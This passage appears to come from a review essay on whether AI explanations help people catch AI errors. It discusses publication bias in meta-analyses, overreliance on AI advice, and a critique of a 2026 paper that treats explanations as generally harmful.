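People can even give higher ratings to the less useful explanation. Schemmer and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI. Participants spotted the AI's mistakes better when it explained itself with examples than with rules, but they preferred the rules and trusted them more.

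### Publication bias

Researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, and journals may be less likely to accept it. Small studies are especially prone to this bias because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. Meta-analysts therefore check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.

Haag found no sign of publication bias in the comparison of explained and unexplained advice. Atf and Lewis also report little publication bias, but they judged this by looking at a graph. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it when they compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. They found it in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated benefit of 0.64 may be too high.

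None of these checks covers overreliance. A researcher who finds no change in accuracy can still analyse correct and incorrect advice separately, and is more likely to emphasise the result if it is striking. A finding that explanations make people miss errors is surprising and memorable, so it could get more attention than a null result. Researchers can guard against selective emphasis by registering their predictions in advance, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they repeated the apartment experiment.

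### Explanations as a general danger

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), nearly 50 authors in all, present the harm from explanations as established. They cite evidence that explanations "can impair users' ability to detect AI errors", and they list the idea that explanations can calibrate trust as one of five false assumptions in the field. Their criticism covers only explanations added afterwards to complex models, not transparent models.

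Explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. For example, people who saw charts explaining job applicants' scores stayed closer to the wrong scores. But it is too strong to say that explanations can't calibrate trust, because people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations of law school questions accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones.

The pooled results don't support a general claim that explanations damage people's judgement. If explanations did, they should make decisions less accurate on average, but Haag found a small gain. Even in the studies with a low risk of bias, the interval includes an average loss of at most 0.04 standard deviations, or less than half a percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. Explanations could still make people generally worse at detecting errors, since people could miss more of the AI's mistakes without becoming less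 accurate overall. But the evidence for this comes from individual experiments, and their results conflict.

Afroogh and colleagues also use some of those experiments selectively. They correctly report that a biased AI with explanations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, but they don't mention that the same AI without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. They also say that the mere presence of an explanation can increase overreliance, and support this with a finding that people handled wrong advice best in the conditions they trusted least. That finding closely resembles the conclusion Buçinca and colleagues drew from their experiment with meals, which had no group that received advice without explanations.

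Their practical advice is more convincing. They want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems, so that users don't have to judge a system by its explanations. If explanations improve accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, a hospital can't count on them to help staff catch a model's mistakes and needs to test the model itself.
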